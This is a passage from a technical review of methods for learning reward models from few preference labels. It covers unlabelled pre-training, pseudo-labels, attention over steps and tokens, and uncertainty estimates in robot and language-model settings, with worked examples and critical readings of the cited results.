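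SDP collects 50,000 steps from a random policy and gives every step the lowest possible reward, which is zero in the main experiments. It trains the reward model to predict these values with a squared-error loss. It then gives the same steps to the policy's learning algorithm as experience, and lets the policy act and learn for a short time before the first query. Queries come only from the behaviour produced after that, so the trainer does not have to compare random movements.

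#### Gains with scripted and human teachers

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE and three of its extensions on nine simulated tasks, with five runs per setting. In 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, SDP significantly improved either the final return or the average return over training, and it never made either significantly worse. With two measures per combination and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant improvements. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the methods without SDP received the same random data.

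SDP also works when the trainer rates single clips with numbers instead of comparing pairs. With as few as 60 ratings, its final performance was comparable to that of training on the true reward.

Sixteen people took part in a further test on two simple tasks, and three of them did both. Seven used 40 labels to teach a pendulum to swing up and balance, and twelve used 48 to teach a cart to balance a pole. SDP beat PEBBLE significantly on each task in either final return or average return over training. On the cart task, it did about as well with people as with a scripted teacher. Fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies that Muslimani and Taylor surveyed had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors, so this is better evidence than most methods have. But the researchers chose the two tasks because they need few labels, and twelve of the sixteen participants worked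 in AI or machine learning.

#### What the pre-training changes

It is less clear why SDP works. In the two-feature model, training on random behaviour with a target of zero would drive the weights towards zero. The first real label would then increase both weights equally, and the knee-lifting clip would again get the higher score. Verma and Kambhampati's equal starting scores led to the same result, since they removed arbitrary preferences but added no correct ones.

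Keeping the poor steps in the fit would have a stronger effect. Random flailing involves a lot of limb movement but hardly any travel, so continuing to train the model to score it zero would mainly hold down the weight on knee height. If this penalized that weight ten times as heavily as the weight on distance, the fitted weights would be (1.55, 0.15), and walking would outscore knee-lifting by 1.55 to 0.46. SDP uses the poor steps only before the first label, so a linear model would lose this benefit. A neural network may retain some of it, because the pre-training also changes its internal features.

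Some of the gain probably comes from better queries and from the policy's early practice. In the rating version on Walker, removing either the reward pre-training or the policy's practice phase made the results worse. Of the three amounts of random data tested, 5,000 steps gave the worst results, and 15,000 did about as well as 50,000 or slightly worse.

#### When poor behaviour contains good steps

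SDP assumes that the true reward of every poor step is close to the minimum. Muslimani and Taylor checked this by computing the true rewards of random behaviour. On Cheetah, no step exceeded 0.007 out of a possible 1, and on Walker the highest value was 0.29. On Quadruped, however, some steps had a reward of nearly 1, because a four-legged robot can easily be upright by accident. SDP gives these steps the same low label as the rest.

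The results suggest that SDP tolerates a moderate number of these errors. It still significantly improved learning from ratings on Quadruped. It also worked with data from policies partly trained on a related task. For example, steps from a Walker learning to stand were about as useful as random steps for teaching it to walk, even though standing upright earns part of the walking reward.

One reason may be that the false labels only set the starting scores. If two clips both start with a score of zero, the first comparison between them changes their scores as easily as it would in an untrained model with equal scores. The danger is greater for good behaviour that no query covers. Its score stays low, so the policy gets little reward for repeating it, and the trainer may never see it.

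With a human teacher, nobody can compute the true rewards to check whether the data are poor enough. Muslimani and Taylor had to use some judgement about this even in their experiments. With a scripted teacher, they counted the steps from the initial exploration phase as poor on six of the nine tasks, but not on Walker, Quadruped or the cart task. With human teachers, they did not count these steps as poor on either task.

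### Choosing a task vector from recorded behaviour

REED and SDP still fit a neural-network reward model to the labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents FB-PbRL, a method that does most of its learning before any labels exist. It learns from a fixed set of recordings and never controls the robot during training.

It builds on *forward–backward representations*, which summarise where a policy is likely to go. For a given policy, the *successor measure* of a state and action counts the expected future visits to every other state and action, with later visits discounted. The method approximates it as a product of two embeddings:

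$$M(s,a,s',a')\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')$$

The forward embedding $F$ describes what the policy will do from the current state and action. The backward embedding $B$ describes a possible destination. The vector $z$ specifies a task, and training produces a policy for each of many randomly drawn values of $z$. For a reward $r$, the matching $z$ is the average of $B(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the recordings, and the estimated value of an action is $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. Choosing $z$ therefore selects a policy without further reinforcement learning.

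Preference labels take the place of the reward in choosing $z$. If the reward is linear in $B$, and the entries of $B$ are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the Bradley–Terry loss for one label becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot b^+}}{e^{z\cdot b^+}+e^{z\cdot b^-}}$$

where $b^+$ and $b^-$ are the average backward embeddings of the preferred and rejected clips. This is logistic regression on learned features. Yang and colleagues describe the method as doing without a reward model, but $z$ is the weight vector of a linear one. It typically has a few hundred entries, compared with tens of thousands of weights in PEBBLE's reward network.

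The program replaces the products in this formula with cosine similarities. The gap between two similarities is at most 2, so the predicted probability can't exceed 0.88. This keeps scores from growing without limit, as they do when an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fits all its labels.

Pre-training has to cover every possible task, so the features it learns may suit the actual task poorly. The full method therefore keeps adjusting $F$, $B$ and the policy along with $z$, using both the recordings and the labels.

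#### Results with 2,000 and 200 labels

Yang and colleagues tested the method on recordings from robots that had sought out unfamiliar states. A scripted teacher gave 2,000 labels per task. The table shows each robot's average true return over four tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Robot | Best earlier method | Choosing $z$ only | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
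| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Reducing the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the average return on Quadruped by only about 10%. At four seconds per label, using 200 would save a person about two hours per task. $z$ probably has more than 200 entries, so the labels alone can't determine it. The small drop in return suggests that many different task vectors lead to similar policies, or that the recordings already narrow down the useful ones.

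Much of the improvement seems to come from the representation itself. When the researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained representation using scores from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, the returns were 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped, which are lower than the full method's but higher than those of the earlier methods. When they used the reward model only to choose $z$, the results were poor on the two Walker tasks examined, because the fitted rewards clustered around middling values.

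The method also did well against others that chose $z$ from true rewards on 10,000 recorded steps. With 2,000 preference labels on clips covering the same number of steps, its average was higher on Cheetah and Quadruped and lower on Walker and the point mass. FB-PbRL adapted its representation to the task while the others kept theirs fixed, so these results do not mean that comparisons carry more information than rewards.

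#### Limits of the recordings

The point mass task, in which a dot has to move to one of four corners, shows how much the method depends on what the recordings cover. After fine-tuning, the method averaged 927 on the top-left goal and 6 on the bottom-right one. The dot rarely visits the bottom right in the recordings, so the representation contains little about how to get there, and few of the labeled comparisons involve it. The best earlier method did better on this goal, but reached only 78.

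Its advantage was also smaller on datasets with human labels. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, it scored 89 with one set of recordings, compared with 75 for the best competing method. With a second, smaller set recorded from people, it scored 70 and the competitor scored 76. On a button-pressing task, its success rate was 71%, compared with 70%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second pen dataset was too small to learn a good representation. Pre-training reduces the need for labels by relying on unlabelled data, so it helps less when unlabelled data is also scarce.

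### Machine-made labels

A program can also label unlabelled experience itself. SURF, a 2022 extension of PEBBLE, uses the current reward model to predict which of two unlabelled clips is better. If the model is confident, the prediction becomes a *pseudo-label*, and SURF trains on it much as it would on a label from the trainer. Muslimani and Taylor ran SURF with a confidence threshold of 0.99 and four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one. SURF also crops the clips to slightly different lengths and keeps the original label, which assumes that removing a few steps would not change the trainer's choice.

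In the comparison by Metcalf and colleagues, SURF helped when labels were scarce:

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | SURF, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels | SURF, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Cheetah | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

On Cheetah, however, SURF with 500 labels did much worse than PEBBLE and hardly better than it did with 50. The experiment does not show why, but early pseudo-labels may have preserved mistakes that later labels would otherwise have corrected.

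The two-feature model shows how this could happen. After about 500 gradient steps on one correct label without weight decay, the model predicts with 99% probability that the trainer will prefer the knee-lifting clip to the walking clip. The true probability is 27%. A threshold of 0.99 would then accept the wrong answer as a pseudo-label. When the model is refit with weight decay, this pseudo-label makes knee height count for twice as much as distance, just as a mistaken answer from the trainer would. RIME's filter can reject correct labels that contradict the model, and pseudo-labels cause a related problem by adding training data that agrees with it.

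Confidence is a poor safeguard here because it grows with training time even when the model has no relevant data. Agreement between separately trained models is a better safeguard. For example, two models that had learned the same label from different starting weights ranked these clips in opposite orders. *LEASE* (2024), an offline method that generates additional clips with a learned model of the robot's dynamics, keeps only pseudo-labels with high confidence and low disagreement. But models that share a bias can agree on a wrong answer. The two models in the example would have been identical if both had started from zero, so they would have agreed on every clip.

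Pseudo-labels that pass a strict filter tend to be the least informative. The reward model already predicts them almost perfectly, so training on them mainly makes its predictions more confident. They can still help a neural network learn smoother features, which may explain why SURF improves results with 50 labels.

Labels from a separate model avoid this circularity. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can compare two clips using a written description of the task. Its labels don't depend on the reward model, so they can differ from the reward model's predictions. They can also distinguish a walking clip from a knee-lifting one before the trainer has answered any queries. But the vision-language model has its own biases. Li and colleagues found that language models used as teachers made errors that depended on the content of the clips, and such errors do not average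 out as labels accumulate. If the vision-language model consistently labels a high knee as a good stride, more of its labels will only reinforce that error in the reward model. A few human labels on pairs where the two models disagree would be a sensible check.

### Language models as pre-trained reward models

Reward models for text are the largest example of learning a representation first. Developers usually take a language model that has already learned to predict text, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it on human comparisons. The language model's pre-training resembles REED's, since in both the model learns to predict what comes next. But text, unlike a robot's transitions, contains opinions, in the form of reviews, corrections, arguments and advice, so a language model's features can already reflect some of what people value in an answer.

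Even so, early reward models learned very little from small comparison sets. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a larger reward model that stood in for people. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Larger models improved faster beyond that point but did not reach it with many fewer comparisons. Gao and colleagues warned that this threshold might be an artefact of their setup, and the models are now several generations old.

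Later studies suggest that the threshold depends on how researchers construct the data and fit the model. Pukdee and colleagues needed only a quarter as many pairs when each pair included the best of 16 answers. Yao and colleagues trained only the last layer of a language model, and a penalty that set most of that layer's weights to zero improved accuracy even with 800 labels.

Training the whole network lets it adapt more to the task, but also makes it more able to memorise the labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao found that overfitting can begin after one or two passes through the data, which allows very little training when there are only a few hundred comparisons. Freezing the lower layers avoids most of this overfitting, provided the existing features include what the labellers care about.

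Pre-training also affects how a reward model scores unfamiliar answers, which is probably why the models in *Helping or Herding?* disagreed most when they started from different pretrained networks. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network give more consistent scores, but if that network's features favour long or confident answers, the models are likely to share the error. Comparing reward models built on different networks can reveal some of these errors without new labels, though only further human comparisons can show which model is right.

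## Attention over steps and features

Pre-training can give a reward model better features, but each label still covers a whole segment. Working out which steps led to the trainer's choice is the *credit assignment* problem.

### One label for fifty steps

Suppose Walker shuffles its feet for 49 steps of a clip and pushes off strongly in one. The trainer prefers this clip to one where the robot stands still, which scores 0. A reward of 0.02 on every step fits this label as well as a reward of 1 on the push-off alone, but over a 1,000-step episode they reward different behaviour:

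| Behaviour | Reward spread evenly | Reward on the push-off |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling only | 20 | 0 |
| One push-off every 50 steps | 20 | 20 |
| One push-off every 25 steps | 20 | 40 |

With the even reward, a policy gains nothing by learning to push off.

The usual Bradley–Terry fit tends towards the even solution or a worse one, because the label's gradient is the same for every step of the preferred clip. If the 49 shuffling steps look alike to the model, their gradients add up, and their shared score rises 49 times as fast as the push-off's. Comparing the push-off clip with pure shuffling would correct this, but an early dataset may not contain that query.

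Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard reward model gave nearly flat rewards on simulated robot arms. In a task where the arm unplugs a peg, more than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model scored most steps between 0.4 and 0.5. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* also reports rewards that hardly differ between states, on the Cheetah task. A better explanation than the one Gao and colleagues give is that every step in a clip gets the same gradient. They argue that the loss stops pushing two clips apart once the preferred one is ahead, which isn't quite right, since the gradient only falls from 0.5 at a reward gap of 0 to 0.27 at a gap of 1.

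### Weighting the steps

In a neural network, *attention* is a calculation that gives each part of the input a weight, and the weights depend on the input itself. (It is unrelated to how carefully a trainer watches a clip.) Applied to the steps of a segment, it replaces the plain total reward in the Bradley–Terry model with

$$\hat R=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{H}e^{u_k}}$$

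where $H$ is the number of steps and $u_t$ is a relevance score that the network computes for step $t$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If all 50 relevance scores are equal, every weight is 0.02. If the push-off's score is 5 higher than the rest, its weight is 0.75 and the others are 0.005 each. A label then raises the push-off's reward three times as fast as the shared reward of the 49 shuffling steps.

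Attention can ignore a step or feature in one clip and use it in another, whereas methods such as R2N drop irrelevant inputs for every clip.

However, the formula doesn't determine which steps should get high weights. In a preferred clip, fitting raises the relevance of any step whose reward is already above the clip's weighted average and lowers the relevance of the rest. With few labels, the steps that gain weight may therefore be those that happened to start with higher rewards.

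### Preference Transformer

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) built a reward model on this formula. They questioned the standard model's assumptions that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. People watch a clip in order, so earlier events can affect how they judge later ones. A few striking moments may also determine which clip they prefer.

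The model has two parts. A *causal transformer*, the kind of network used in GPT models, reads the states and actions in order and produces an embedding for each step that depends only on that step and earlier ones. A *preference attention layer* then turns each embedding into a reward $\hat r_t$ and two vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$. The relevance of step $t$ as viewed from step $i$ is the dot product $q_i\cdot k_t$. The layer turns these into weights separately for each $i$ and averages them:

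$$w_t=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

The weight of a step therefore depends on the whole clip, including later steps, while its reward depends only on the past. When the program trains a policy, it gives the model the most recent steps and uses only the current step's reward $\hat r_t$. The weights affect the policy only through their effect on the rewards during fitting.

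Kim and colleagues used 300 human labels, given in three rounds, and rewards that depend on the past to teach Hopper to do two backflips in one jump. A model that scores each step separately failed, probably because the robot's state doesn't record how many times it has already flipped.

The main experiments used recorded behaviour from three groups of tasks: a four-legged robot in a maze, Hopper and a two-legged walker, and a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. The researchers themselves labelled randomly chosen pairs of 100-step clips, with 100 labels per dataset for medium mazes, 1,000 for large mazes, and 100 or 500 for the other tasks.

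### Comparisons at equal label counts

The first six rows of the table show average results from Kim and colleagues, with eight runs per dataset. The last two rows show averages over eight robot-arm tasks from Gao and colleagues, with five runs per task. Arm results are success rates in percent, and the others are on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

| Tasks | Teacher | Labels | Separate steps, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
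|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | People | 100 or 1,000 | 20 | 49 |
| Mazes | Script | 100 or 1,000 | 26 | 50 |
| Walking and hopping | People | 100 or 500 | 62 | 84 |
| Walking and hopping | Script | 100 or 500 | 80 | 80 |
| Lifting and moving objects | People | 100 or 500 | 73 | 75 |
| Lifting and moving objects | Script | 100 or 500 | 77 | 78 |
| Meta-World arm tasks | Script | 100 | 45 | 34 |
| Meta-World arm tasks | Script | 200 | 42 | 39 |

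Preference Transformer has a large advantage over the standard model in the mazes, with both human and scripted teachers. On the walking and hopping tasks, the advantage appears only with human labels, as one would expect if people weight moments unequally, since a scripted teacher weights every step equally. But most of that gap comes from one Hopper dataset, where the standard model scored 12 and Preference Transformer 85. On the other three datasets, the standard model averaged 79 and Preference Transformer 83.

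The low Hopper score may have a simpler cause. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that policies did much worse on some walking and hopping tasks unless the standard reward model's outputs passed through a function that replaces negative values with zero. In these tasks an episode ends when the robot falls, so if each step has a negative reward, falling early can give a higher total reward. Kim and colleagues' standard model did not use this function.

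The Preference Transformer paper also compares its model with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence in order. The LSTM's rewards depend on the past, but all steps count equally. With human labels it scored 24 in the mazes, not much better than the standard model, so access to the past isn't enough by itself. The two networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining gain comes from the weights.

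Preference Transformer had a higher success rate than the standard model on only one of the eight Meta-World tasks with 100 labels, and on two with 200. It never succeeded in a task where the arm sweeps an object. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model is too complex for so few labels. With the published settings, its attention layers alone contain about 390,000 weights, compared with about 70,000 in the entire standard model.

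The problem persisted with more labels in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. With 2,000 crowdsourced labels per dataset, rewards from Preference Transformer led to worse policies and less stable training on walking and running tasks than rewards from a standard model. In one 712-step Hopper episode, the standard model's reward followed the robot's jumps, landing and fall. Preference Transformer's reward hardly responded to them and repeated a pattern every 200 steps.

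The model had learned from 200-step clips. The researchers attribute the pattern to cutting longer episodes into pieces of that length before scoring them, so that each piece starts without any history. Kim and colleagues instead give the model a window that moves forward with every step, which should avoid this problem. The result is therefore a reason for caution with long episodes, but not a clean test of the original method.

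Other researchers have extended attention from steps to groups of features. *PrefMMT* (2024) encodes states and actions separately, then uses attention to relate them. Its tests gave every model the same 100 human labels per task. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses PrefMMT as a baseline and calls it the current state of the art among reward models that take sequences as input. More complex attention models can evidently work with 100 labels, but the Meta-World results show that they don't reliably beat a simple sum.

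### Weights from a model of the environment

Preference Transformer has to learn its weights from the same labels as its rewards. In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) take the weights from a network trained without labels. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, adds four steps to PEBBLE.

1. The program trains a transformer on stored behaviour to predict the next state from the states and actions so far.
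2. It passes each labelled clip through this transformer and records how much attention the final prediction gives to each step. The average over the network's layers is the step's importance, $\alpha_t$.
3. It adds up the reward model's current scores for the clip. If the total is $\hat G$, the target for step $t$ is $\alpha_t\hat G$.
4. It fits the reward model to the labels and the targets together, by minimising

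$$\text{preference loss}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\hat r_t-\alpha_t\hat G\right)^2$$

REED also learns to predict the next state, but uses the prediction to shape the reward model's features rather than to divide credit between steps. Hindsight PRIOR uses an ordinary reward model that scores each step separately, so there are no extra weights to learn from the labels.

The method assumes that people notice and base their choice on the steps that best predict what follows. This seems plausible in the push-off example, because the push-off determines where the robot goes next. If the push-off's importance is 0.75 and the clip's total is 1, its target is 0.75.

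However, the targets can't separate good moments from bad ones within a clip. If Walker takes a good stride and then falls, both events may be important, but their targets both have the same sign as the clip's total. The reward model can learn only from the labels that the stride was good and the fall was bad.

#### Gains and label budgets

Verma and Metcalf used an error-free scripted teacher and five runs per task. On Walker, the teacher gave 100 labels, ten at a time. The robot-arm tasks used between 400 and 10,000 labels. The table shows performance averaged over training, relative to a policy trained on the true reward.

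| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | Hindsight PRIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Cheetah | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Robot arms (average of six) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Hindsight PRIOR clearly helped on Cheetah and the robot arms. On Walker it beat PEBBLE but not SURF, which trains on its own confident predictions, and on Quadruped it made no difference. It was also more robust to labeling mistakes. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with every label correct.

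The paper also claims that the method reaches 80% success on robot-arm tasks with as little as half the labels. The evidence is learning curves from runs in which labels arrived every 5,000 steps. A run that reaches 80% earlier has used fewer labels but also fewer training steps, so the curves can't show whether the method needs fewer labels or learns the policy faster.

Two further tests suggest that the choice of weights matters. When Verma and Metcalf gave every step the same importance, the results were about as good as PEBBLE's or slightly better. This fits the finding that ordinary reward models already produce flat rewards, since forcing them to be flat would change little. When they replaced the targets with another way of including the environment's dynamics, the gain was smaller than Hindsight PRIOR's. But when they made $\lambda$ so large that the labels hardly counted, the policy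 learned nothing, so the importance weights alone don't define the task.

#### Weights from one demonstration

Gao and colleagues compute the weights from a single recording of the task done well. For each step of a labelled clip, the program finds the most similar state and action in the recording and gives the step a higher weight the closer the match. The Bradley–Terry model then uses these weights in the same weighted sum as in Preference Transformer.

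On the eight Meta-World tasks, average success rose from 45% to 62% with 100 labels and from 42% to 69% with 200. The largest gain with 100 labels was on closing a box, where success rose from 2% to 47%. Imitating the demonstration without labels succeeded in only 18% of attempts at that task, so the preferences and the demonstration both contributed. A likely drawback is that good steps may get low weights if they come from an approach that the single demonstration doesn't show.

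The same demonstration weights worked less well with Hindsight PRIOR's method of setting targets than in the weighted sum. With 200 labels, success on three of the tasks averaged 36% with the targets, 61% with the weighted sum and 32% with the standard model. Gao and colleagues suggest that fitting the targets conflicts with fitting the labels. One source of conflict is that a state can have a high weight in one clip and a low weight in another, but a model that scores steps separately has to give it the same reward in both.

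#### Where the information comes from

The source of the attention weights matters because 100 labels can't determine them separately for each clip. Choosing one decisive step out of 50 takes 5.6 bits. With 100 labels there are 200 clips, so choosing a step in each takes more than 1,100 bits, while the labels carry at most 100 bits.

Attention can therefore reduce the number of labels needed only if something else narrows the choice. This could be a pattern that holds across clips, such as turning towards the goal in a maze, or it could be unlabelled behaviour or a demonstration. The results fit this account. Attention learned from the labels alone helped in the mazes and often hurt on Meta-World, while weights from a demonstration helped on nearly all the same Meta-World tasks. None of these studies measured how many labels each method needs to reach a fixed level of performance given the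 same amount of policy practice.

### Misallocated attention in language models

Reward models for text nearly always use attention because they start from language models that use it. The network usually reads the prompt and then the answer as one sequence of *tokens*, or word fragments, and computes the score from the last token. It scores the two answers of a pair separately.

*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) argues that discriminative reward models give too much weight to the end of the text. Zang trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and divided each test sequence into ten equal parts. The model's attention was spread fairly evenly over the parts when it ranked a pair correctly, but rose sharply towards the end when it made a mistake. Hiding the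 text from the beginning barely affected accuracy until about 80% was hidden, after which accuracy fell steeply.

The masking test's result doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the reward model. Both sequences in a pair start with the same prompt, so they differ only in what follows it. A reward model could ignore much of the prompt and still rank many pairs correctly. That would be a weakness if the right answer depends on the prompt, but the masking test can't distinguish it from a sensible focus on the part that differs.

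Zang blames causal attention, which lets each token use earlier tokens but not later ones. The last token can therefore draw on the whole text, but the network's representation of the prompt can't depend on the answer. Zang mistakenly describes causal attention as preventing tokens from interacting with earlier ones.

Zang's remedy, *interaction distillation*, uses a smaller language model as a teacher, which reads both answers together with bidirectional attention. Zang first trained the teacher on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. An extra loss then trains the last layer of the reward model to reproduce the teacher's attention pattern. The method adds about 5% to training time and no extra computation when scoring an answer.

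With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model, average accuracy on six unfamiliar test sets rose from 64.8% to 68.1%, compared with 66.9% for the best of the other methods tested. The largest gain was on reasoning, from 61.4% to 67.2%. Zang also trained policies on the new reward model and on a standard one, and used GPT-4o to compare their answers. Excluding ties, the new policy won 61% of comparisons on helpfulness, 66% on harmlessness and 62% on summaries.

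Much of the gain depends on the teacher's own training. Without SNLI, the win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. They fell by 8.3 points without the part of the loss that concerns attention within each sequence, and by 2.4 without the part that concerns attention between the two answers. As with the robots, information from outside the preference labels improved the attention. Zang didn't vary the number of labels, so the study doesn't show whether the method would help more when labels are scarce.

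### What attention maps show

An attention map shows the weights a network gives to each part of its input, but these weights may not explain the network's output. In the maze clips that Kim and colleagues plotted, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. Verma and Metcalf found a similar pattern in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the prediction network gave high weight to the point from which the character jumped. It is plausible that these moments matter, but the evidence comes from a few illustrative clips.

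A high weight may not affect the score. If every step in a clip has a reward of 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.3 whatever the weights are. In Preference Transformer, a high weight on step 30 may also reflect something that happened at step 10, because the embedding for step 30 contains information about all earlier steps. The policy trains only on $\hat r_t$, so a peak in the weights doesn't mean that the policy earns more reward there.

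Attention maps can still reveal problems worth checking. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied policies for a version of Pong with a second, distracting ball. The maps showed that some policies kept attending to that ball, and their play confirmed that they still responded to it.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining language-model reward models, includes a related method that uses each network component's output to estimate how much the component contributes to the score. On two reward models in production use, these estimates did not predict causal importance, meaning how much the score changes when someone intervenes on the component. This is a reason to confirm such estimates by intervention.

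For a robot clip, the equivalent intervention is to replace the push-off with another shuffling step and score the clip again. This requires no labels and shows whether the reward model uses the push-off. Finding out whether the trainer cares about the push-off requires asking them to compare two clips that differ almost only in that step.

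## Choosing queries and allowing for uncertainty

A reward model fitted to a hundred labels will produce some wrong scores, whatever features it uses. Estimating which scores are unreliable can help train the policy and choose the next queries.

### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

The usual estimate of uncertainty comes from an *ensemble*, several reward models fitted separately. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) uses three networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same labels in different random batches. The policy trains on the average of the three networks' scores, and the standard deviation of those scores measures the uncertainty.

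The two copies of the two-feature model, trained on the single (1, 1) label from different starting weights, show why this can work. Both predict a gap of 2.94 for the labelled pair, but one scores the knee-lifting clip 1.41 and the other scores it 7.41. The label determined only the sum of the weights, so the copies give different scores to clips whose scores depend on anything else.

With weight decay of 0.1 and enough training, however, both copies end at (1.06, 1.06), because the penalised loss has a single minimum. They then agree about every clip, and both wrongly rank knee-lifting above walking. The earlier disagreement came from the random starting weights, and weight decay removed it even though the label still doesn't show how to divide the credit between distance and knee height.

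Members of an ensemble rarely converge to identical weights, but they can still share errors. A labelling mistake by the trainer misleads all of them, and so does an accidental correlation in the labelled clips, such as the one between joint speed and reward in Tien and colleagues' Reacher experiment. Members with the same architecture also tend to generalise to unfamiliar behaviour in similar ways.

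*Bootstrapping* fits each ensemble member to a random resample of the labels. With 100 labels, each resample contains about 63 different ones. Comparing the members shows how much the fit depends on individual labels, but it doesn't reveal a bias that all the labels share. Using different pretrained networks can reveal more, since *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models built from different pretrained networks agreed least.

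Three scores also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If they were independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about half. This may not matter much in practice, since Liang and colleagues got similar learning speeds with three, five and seven ensemble members on a door-opening task.

### A bonus for uncertain behaviour

RUNE, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds the ensemble's standard deviation to the reward:

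$$r_{\text{total}}=\hat r_{\text{mean}}+\beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}},\qquad \beta_t=0.05\,(1-\rho)^t$$

The policy then tries behaviour on which the reward models disagree, so clips of that behaviour become available for queries. RUNE also chooses its queries by disagreement, so the trainer is likely to see those clips.

Because scores lie between −1 and 1, the bonus adds at most about 0.05 per step at the start of training. It then halves every 700 to 70,000 training steps, depending on $\rho$. A bonus this small can only change the policy's choice between behaviours with similar scores.

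The table shows average success rates over six robot-arm tasks, with an error-free scripted teacher and five runs per task.

| Labels per task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–10,000 | 90% | 97% |
| Half as many | 82% | 95% |

On every task, RUNE with half the labels did at least as well as PEBBLE with all of them. But the results varied widely between runs, and even the smallest budget was 500 labels. Rewarding unfamiliar states, or transitions that a model of the robot's dynamics predicts poorly, also helped PEBBLE learn faster, though less than RUNE did.

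Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, extend the bonus to three kinds of uncertainty. Their program learns ensembles of reward models, dynamics models and value functions, and uses them to plan each action:

1. It proposes many sequences of actions and predicts where each one leads.
2. It adds up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the final state, with a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value.
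3. The robot takes the first action of the best sequence, and the program plans again.

When the label budget runs out, a learned policy takes over and the bonuses stop.

On ten robot-arm tasks, success averaged over a million steps was 76.1% for UBP2 and 60.8% for RUNE. A version of UBP2 that ignored uncertainty, both in planning and in choosing queries, reached 62.6%, so most of UBP2's lead comes from using uncertainty rather than from planning itself. RUNE did no better than MRN, which has no uncertainty bonus and reached 61.6%. RUNE's own paper reports a more favourable result.

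Nabail and colleagues also prove that UBP2's average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, provided its value estimates keep improving. The proof assumes well-calibrated uncertainty, which an ensemble does not guarantee.

### A penalty for uncertain behaviour

Zhu and colleagues use uncertainty in the opposite way, with a pessimistic estimator that scores each policy by the lowest value still plausible given the labels.

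For a linear reward with fitted weights $\hat\theta$, the plausible weights form a *confidence set*:

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta)\le f^2,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top$$

where $x_i$ is the feature difference in query $i$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The radius $f$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, with $d$ features and $n$ labels. The set is narrow in directions that many queries measured and wide in the others. If a policy has average features $\phi_\pi$, its lowest plausible value is

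$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot(\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi-v)\big\|$$

The penalty uses a reference vector $v$ because comparisons measure only differences between clips. If every clip has the same value for some feature, no label can determine that feature's weight, but the weight cannot affect the choice of policy either. Subtracting $v$, a typical feature vector, keeps this harmless uncertainty out of the penalty.

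The penalty, unlike an ensemble's disagreement, doesn't depend on how the program trained the model. After the single (1, 1) label, with $\lambda=0.1$, the norm in the formula is 0.98 for the labelled difference and 9.0 for the difference between the knee-lifting and walking clips. The penalty would therefore still be large for the two copies that agreed after weight decay. PreferenceEKF's covariance matrix contains similar information.

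The penalty leads to a guarantee about the policy as well as the reward model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

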